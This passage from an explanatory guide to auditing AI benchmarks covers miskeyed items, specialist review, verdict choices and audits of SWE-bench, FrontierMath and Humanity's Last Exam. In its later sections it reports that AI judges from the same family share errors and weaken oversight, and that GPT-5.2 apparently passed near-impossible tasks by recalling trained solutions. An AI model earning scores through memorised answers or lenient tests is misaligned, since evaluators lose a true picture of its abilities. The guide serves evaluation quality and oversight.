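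The same problem affects AI models that grade others, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) concludes. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper's measure of similarity also uses agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to their answers. One of the paper's judges, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded 38 models on about 8,700 items each, and five of those models were from its own family. An evaluator who uses a judge from the same family as the model under test risks missing the errors they share. Adding a different company's model is a modest improvement, since Kim and colleagues saw similar errors across companies too. A person with relevant training, or a program that runs the code, is a better addition because they can fail in different ways.

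### Tests that mix several skills

A single total score can also rank the wrong people as strong. Suppose 90 engineers and 10 pharmacists take a test with 90 engineering questions and 10 pharmacology questions. The engineers get 75% of the engineering questions right and, by guessing, 25% of the pharmacology questions. The pharmacists get 35% of the engineering questions right and 95% of the pharmacology questions. The engineers' average total is 70 and the pharmacists' is about 41, so the pharmacists rank as the weakest respondents even though they know the most pharmacology.

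If scores vary by 8 points within each group, a sound pharmacology question has an item-rest correlation of −0.33. The invented miskeyed item earlier had −0.26, so the sound question would come ahead of it in the review queue. If the analyst computes the rest score from only the other nine pharmacology questions, the same question, with the same key, has a correlation of +0.38.

Hardy and colleagues count an item as bad if it has a wrong key, is graded incorrectly, is ambiguous, or requires a skill outside the test's purpose. Their index doesn't distinguish between these problems. A pharmacology question would be a bad item on an engineering exam, but it belongs on a test of general knowledge, and removing it would make that test worse.

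AI models may not have strong specialties of this kind. Hardy and colleagues hypothesise that one ability dominates, because current language models share the same basic training, predicting text from the internet. They test this on five MMLU subjects, but those are all academic multiple-choice questions, and differences may be larger between tasks that have less in common.

Land and Bikel found such differences for the six reward models in their panel. When they re-estimated each model's ability on each part of the data, the reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on mathematics, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. They describe these deviations as modest, but the effect on a single item can be large because the fitted curves are steep. On the GSM8K questions, a model whose overall ability equals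 an item's difficulty has a predicted 63% chance of choosing the key. If its mathematical ability is 0.3 lower, the chance is 31%. Six such models among 114 won't distort the ranking, but several specialised models in a small panel could distort it badly.

The same difficulty arises with graders. A pharmacist who judges AI outputs on all sorts of topics might be right on 55% of the anchor items overall and 95% of those about medicines. The weighting formula for graders gives a verdict a weight of 0.2 at 55% accuracy and 2.9 at 95%, so an analyst who uses the overall figure gives the pharmacist's verdict on a drug dose very little weight. Scoring graders by topic solves this but needs many more anchors, because five right out of five on medicines gives a 95% interval with a lower limit of only 0.57.

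### Telling the causes apart

*Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, about computerised adaptive tests, warns that no single index reliably detects a miskeyed item, and that a low difficulty value with a negative correlation can also come from an ambiguous item or one with several correct answers. The table lists the main patterns, their possible causes, and the evidence that would distinguish those causes.

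| Pattern in the answers | Possible causes | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong respondents converge on one distractor while weak ones scatter | Wrong key; a trap; a shared error among similar models | A proof, calculation or experiment; a specialist's reasons for each option; answers from people or unrelated models |
| The key and a distractor attract equally strong respondents | Duplicate options; wording with two readings | Comparing the options' meaning; asking respondents how they read the question |
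| Those who choose the key have low totals but do well on the same topic | A sound item that needs a different skill | A rest score from items on that topic, and a specialist's view of whether the topic belongs on the test |
| Strong respondents choose the opposite of what a "not" or "least" question asks for | Misreading of the negative; wrong key | Rewording the question positively and testing it again |
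| Most respondents choose a distractor, but the strongest choose the key | A popular misconception; a majority that was right and a key that strong respondents also get wrong | A proof or experiment that doesn't rely on either group |
| Every respondent misses the item | Wrong key; no correct option; a grading fault; an item too hard for the whole panel | The raw answers, checked by hand; a specialist's own solution |
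| Most respondents choose the key, and stronger ones do so more often | A sound item; an error that the key and the strong respondents share | Specialists' reading of a random sample of unflagged items; a respondent's challenge, backed by a proof |

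## Sending flagged items to specialists and acting on their verdicts

Proofs, experiments and specialists' reasons can show whether a flagged item has a wrong key or is a trap, but they take time to produce. Whoever runs the review has to decide how many items to send, who reads them, and what those readers may see before giving a verdict.

### How long the queue should be

In Land and Bikel's results, GPT-5.4 found a problem (a wrong key or a subjective item) in 81% of the 874 items that their score flagged and in about 3% of the rest. A reviewer would therefore read an average of 1.2 flagged items to find one problem, compared with 33 of the others. The flagged items contain roughly 56% of all the problems.

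The share of flagged items that are problems also falls further down the queue. It was 93% among the 437 items with the highest scores, which leaves 69% for the other 437.

| Items | Number | Share with a problem | Problems | Items read per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the queue | 437 | 93% | 405 | 1.1 |
| Second half of the queue | 437 | 69% | 303 | 1.4 |
| Unflagged items | 18,290 | about 3% | about 550 | 33 |

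If two specialists spend 20 minutes each on an item, the whole queue takes 583 hours, or about 15 working weeks for one person. The unflagged items would take another 12,000 hours, or about six years. A team with 300 hours could read the first 450 items and would find a little over 400 problems.

The 56% is rough because it relies on a rounded 3%. The unrounded figure could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the share of problems the queue caught could be between 53% and 61%. GPT-5.4's own mistakes matter more. If it wrongly marked 1% of the sound unflagged items as faulty, about 180 of the 550 "missed" problems are not problems, and the queue caught about 66%. If it shares errors with the models it was judging, it passed some faulty items as sound, and the true share is lower.

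Another 164 items go into the queue because they have no score. Every generative model missed 27 of them, and the most common answer to the other 137 was tied or invalid.

### Measuring what the flags miss

A specialist can check the 3% fault rate by reading a random sample of unflagged items. The sample has to be fairly large, because a small change in that rate among 18,290 items means hundreds of missed problems. The table assumes that specialists confirm the 708 problems in the queue and find faults in 3% of the sample.

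| Unflagged items read | Faults found | 95% interval for the fault rate | Share of all problems that the queue caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 31% to 79% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 43% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 48% to 65% |

A sample of 100 can show that the flags miss something but gives only a rough idea of how much. The sample should also include some of the 1,658 items on which every model agreed with the key.

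The sampled items should be mixed with the flagged ones in random order and left unmarked, because specialists who know that a program has flagged an item will expect to find a fault in it. The sampled items also show how often a specialist condemns an item that the others consider sound. This rate is worth watching throughout the review, because even with 400 sampled items, more than half of what the specialists read will have a fault, and they may notice and start to expect one.

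How to draw the sample depends on its purpose. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that look for flaws in multiple-choice questions, such as unclear wording or an answer that test-takers can guess from the options. They had GPT-5 judge the questions first. Then, for each benchmark and type of flaw, they sampled up to ten questions it had flagged and up to ten it had not. A purely random sample might have contained few examples of the rarer flaws. But a balanced sample over-represents flagged items, so it can't be used directly to estimate how common a flaw is. An auditor who wants to test judges and also estimate how common flaws are should record which pool each item came from.

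### The review itself

1. Give each item to two specialists who work in the item's own subject.
2. Remove the key, the vote counts and any sign that a program flagged the item. If the item is an AI output, remove the graders' verdicts.
3. Have each specialist answer alone, write down the reasons, and say whether another answer is defensible.
4. Show both specialists the key, the main rival answer and the best arguments for each. Include the same number of arguments on each side, so that the count doesn't reveal which is more popular.
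5. Ask each specialist for a final verdict and, if it has changed, for the argument that changed it.
6. Send disagreements to a third specialist, who reads all the reasons and decides or marks the item as unresolved.

Subject knowledge matters in step 1 because many faulty questions look fine to an educated reader without it. Truong and colleagues found an MMLU clinical knowledge question whose key says that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise, but an exercise physiologist would know that it rises. Other questions in that set ask for things like the "second most common" condition, which can vary by place and year. A reviewer who checked one set of figures might confirm the key without noticing that another hospital's figures would contradict it. Balepur and colleagues chose not to use crowd workers for a related reason, citing earlier work in which such workers disagreed with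 experts about question quality 25% of the time.

Step 2 is there because someone who knows the recorded answer can usually find a reason for it. GPT-5.4's prompt identified the benchmark's answer, which may be one reason the model sometimes judged a key correct when the item was subjective.

Sometimes the answer key can't be hidden from the specialists. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit, published in July 2026, of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model must change a codebase to pass tests it can't see. The engineers judged each task before seeing an automated pipeline's conclusions about it, but they had the tests and the reference solution from the start. They needed the tests to decide whether those tests were fair, but someone who has just seen one working solution may find it natural that the tests require exactly that one. The engineers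 could instead have read only the task description first, written down what any correct solution must do, and then opened the tests.

AI help fits best after step 3. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the first 100 GSM8K questions, each with its answer key and several models' answers. For each question, o1 judged whether it was valid and gave a short reason for a human to check. The researchers report 98% precision. Most of the faults in those questions were grading errors, which people can find quickly and safely by checking an AI's reasoning. But when the dispute is over which answer is correct, a specialist who starts from an AI's reasons may repeat its mistake.

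### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When to use it | Example | What happens to the old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The key is the only defensible answer | The question about the Cope rearrangement | Nothing |
| Rekey | The key is wrong and another option is right | An MMLU question whose key names the wrong test for clubbed fingertips | Mark them again with the new key |
| Accept two answers | Two options are right | MATH items that give one answer in two notations | Mark them again, with a point for either |
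| Rewrite | A change of wording would make the item sound | A question about a determinant, described below | Discard them and run the models again |
| Drop | No version of the item is worth the trouble | A preference item about checkers, described below | Remove the item from every score |

The determinant question, a MATH item in Land and Bikel's data, asks for the determinant of 7A when the determinant of A is −1. The key, −49, is right if A is 2×2, while the main rival, −7ⁿ, is right for an n×n matrix. Unless the question gives the size, a careful reader should choose the rival. Adding "2×2" to the question makes the key correct.

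In the checkers item, which comes from RM-Bench, the user asks "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" and both replies refuse, as though the question were about domestic violence. The benchmark records one refusal as better, but neither should win. Sixty-six of the 137 items with ties or invalid answers were code questions from the same benchmark. In one, both replies filter a list with the same loop. Accepting both replies on such an item would raise every model's score, so dropping it is better.

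The choice of verdict can change a ranking, even when everyone agrees that the items are faulty. Suppose two models take a 100-item benchmark that turns out to have ten faulty items. Model A answers 78 of the 90 sound items correctly, and model B answers 76. On the ten faulty items, A chooses the recorded key twice and the main rival option eight times, while B chooses the key six times, the main rival option three times and another option once.

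| Verdict on the ten items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Rekey to the rival | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| Accept both answers | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Drop | 86.7% | 84.4% |

B leads under the recorded key, but A leads under every correction. Rekeying makes the largest difference because it takes points from B and gives them to A, so it needs the strongest evidence, ideally a proof or a source that both specialists accept. A team that is sure the key is wrong but not sure which answer is right should drop or rewrite the item.

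Removing any set of items slightly reorders models that rank close together. Balepur and colleagues allowed for this and found that discarding questions with writing errors changed the models' rankings by more than chance would. An auditor can also allow for it by repeatedly removing the same number of items at random and counting how often the ranking changes as much as it did when the flagged items were removed.

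Repairs can also add faults. The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, which a language model wrote, lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer. Specialists who did not rewrite an item should therefore review the new version.

### Correcting scores that are already public

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how Epoch AI handled three faults in January 2026.

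The grading program for one of the hardest problems had an error, so Epoch AI regraded the models' stored answers and found that five model versions had solved it. The statement of another problem was wrong. Because the stored answers were to a different question, Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on that tier, and only two solved it.

This shortcut saved money but introduced a small bias against weaker models, which had no chance to earn the point. One problem out of 48 is worth about two percentage points. If a model that solves fewer than 10% of the problems has at most a 10% chance of solving this one, skipping it lowers the model's score by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average.

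The third fault was in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written but were marked wrong because it was misstated. Epoch AI corrected the wording but left the scores unchanged because the public set is only illustrative. It also changed the benchmark's version number to 1.1.4, which lets readers tell whether two scores come from the same set of problems.

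An auditor who corrects a key should also check the item's source and any later benchmarks that reused the item, since they may contain the same mistake. JudgeBench's wrong key for the hawk problem came from MMLU-Pro, so correcting one benchmark would not correct the other.

### How large audits chose their items

A reported error rate depends heavily on which items people read.

| Benchmark and date | Items that people or AI systems examined | Result |
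|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500 that one model often failed | At least 82 flawed (59.4% of the 138) |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 of 731 that an automated filter flagged | 249 broken according to engineers, 200 according to agents and a researcher |
| FrontierMath, 2024 | A random subsample | About 1 in 20 with an error |
| FrontierMath, June 2026 | All 350, with AI assistance and human review | 135 corrected and 12 removed (42%) |
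| Humanity's Last Exam | The whole set | 668 verified as correct and 1,143 repaired |

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. Its 500 tasks passed an earlier review in which three engineers read each of 1,699 candidates. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers read each of the 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A separate team checked every fault that an engineer reported.

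In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task is to show Python's type hints in diagrams, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never gives that name, so a working solution that uses another one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not cover. One description covers a single bug in a number-theory routine, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

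The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed. Across the whole benchmark, the share is 16.4% (82 tasks), which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but within months its own audit found that benchmark faulty too. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Two parallel reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the code repeatedly ran tests and investigated failures, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

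The engineers confirmed 87% of the filter's flags, and the agents confirmed 70%. Because both groups read only flagged tasks, these figures don't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. This could be because the filter was accurate or because the engineers assumed that every task they reviewed had something wrong with it. Asking the engineers to review some unflagged tasks as well would have distinguished the two explanations.

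When the FrontierMath benchmark came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in the easier tiers, and 12 corrections and 7 removals in the hardest one.

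Chance can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Even if the 2024 subsample had only 20 problems, a true error rate of 42% would produce one error or none only about three times in 10,000. Epoch AI added problems after 2024, and these may have had more errors, but the 2024 reviewers probably missed many as well. Reviewers with a few hours for a problem that takes days to solve have to rely partly on the writer's solution, so they can miss errors even in a random sample.

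Correcting the errors raised all the models' scores, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says their rankings stayed similar. Wrong keys lower scores without changing the order when all strong models lose about the same number of points to them.

Gema and colleagues re-annotated MMLU questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and published a revised version called MMLU-Redux. In this case, there were enough wrong labels to change the models' rankings, according to Land and Bikel.

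**Humanity's Last Exam.** Auditors first checked every question and answer in this set of about 2,500 expert-level questions, using specialists and cross-checks by AI models, and verified 668 questions. For the faulty questions they thought fixable, two experts independently worked out repairs, models checked the repairs for consistency, and another expert made the final decision. This is the most thorough of the six designs, but it is too expensive for most benchmarks.

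The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality. Estimating how faulty a benchmark is requires a random sample, but a team that wants to fix as many faults as possible in a month should start with flagged items.

### What happens when reviewers read only the failures

Wrong keys can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Suppose a model matches the key on 800 of 1,000 items. On 50 of the 200 misses, the model is right and the key is wrong. On 50 of the 800 matches, both answers are wrong. The model's true score is therefore 80%, the same as its reported score. If reviewers read only the 200 misses, they will correct the first 50 errors and leave the other 50. The reported score will rise to 85%, making it less accurate even though the benchmark has fewer errors.

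The errors that remain after this review are wrong keys that match the majority's answer. If most models share a misconception with the person who wrote the key, those models pass the item, so it isn't flagged and no specialist reads it. Similarly, if specialists read only the AI outputs on which graders disagreed, they never see an output that every grader wrongly accepted.

Errors that lower strong models' scores are probably more common in most benchmarks than errors that raise them, because a wrong key helps a model only if the model gives the same wrong answer. But errors that raise scores are common enough to matter. The faults that OpenAI looked for in SWE-bench Pro included tests that pass incomplete solutions. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69, and the agents' most common label for 4.1%. Fixing those tests would lower scores. The audit of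 SWE-bench Verified would have missed most faults of this kind, because o3 would tend to pass tasks with lenient tests.

A model can also pass a faulty task because it trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI identified as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. Correcting or dropping such tasks removes points that models gained by training on the solutions.

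Reading a sample of the passes removes most of the bias. In the example above, suppose the reviewers read all 200 misses and a random 100 of the 800 passes, and find that 6 of the 100 passes were undeserved. The estimated true score is

$$\frac{800\times0.94+50}{1000}=80.2\%,$$

with a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is far closer to the truth than 85%, and it takes only half as many extra reviews as the misses did.

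The bias can also build up. An auditor who reruns a ranking whenever new models appear will keep finding items on which the strongest models disagree with the key. Each round of corrections moves the key closer to those models' shared answers, which raises their scores and gives them more influence over the next round's flags. This improves the benchmark when the shared answers are right, but when they are wrong and specialists defer to them, the benchmark starts to reward agreement with the current models. Hiding the vote from specialists is the main protection against this.

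### When specialists disagree

Disagreement is common even among good specialists. Suppose two specialists are each right on 90% of the items and err independently. Out of 100 items, both will be right on 81 and exactly one will be right on 18. If the subject is harder and each is right on only 75%, both will be right on 56 and exactly one on 38, so about twice as many items will need a third specialist. Both will be wrong on the remaining items, 1 in the first case and 6 in the second. These are more dangerous than the disagreements, because an item appears settled when both specialists make the same mistake.

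Specialists may also agree that an item is faulty but disagree about what is wrong with it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave one task several labels. The repair depends on the fault, since an overly strict test should be loosened and an incomplete description should be expanded. A review form that records only whether an item is sound or faulty therefore doesn't show which repair is needed.

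A third specialist should weigh each side's reasons instead of casting a deciding vote. A proof outweighs any number of opinions, as it did with the two pyramids on the PSAT. Without a proof, the third specialist can ask each side what observation would change its mind, so that someone can look for it. If no observation would, the item is probably a matter of judgment or convention, and the verdict should be "accept two answers" or "drop".

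Some items will stay unresolved. The audit of Humanity's Last Exam left close to 700 questions neither verified nor repaired. It is better to leave such items out of the headline score and publish the range of scores they could produce, because keeping them in treats doubtful keys as sound, and deleting them for good may remove some of the hardest sound questions. For example, if a model is right on 77 of 96 settled items and four more are unresolved, its headline score is 80.2%, and its score on all 100 will end up between 77% and 81%.

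Unresolved items should stay on a list with the arguments for each side, so that a new argument can reopen them. The list should be public unless the benchmark is secret. People outside the review will find faults that neither the flags nor the sample revealed. Besiroglu and colleagues planned to expand a programme that pays people who report errors in FrontierMath. Such payments attract readers who have worked on a problem long enough to doubt its recorded answer.
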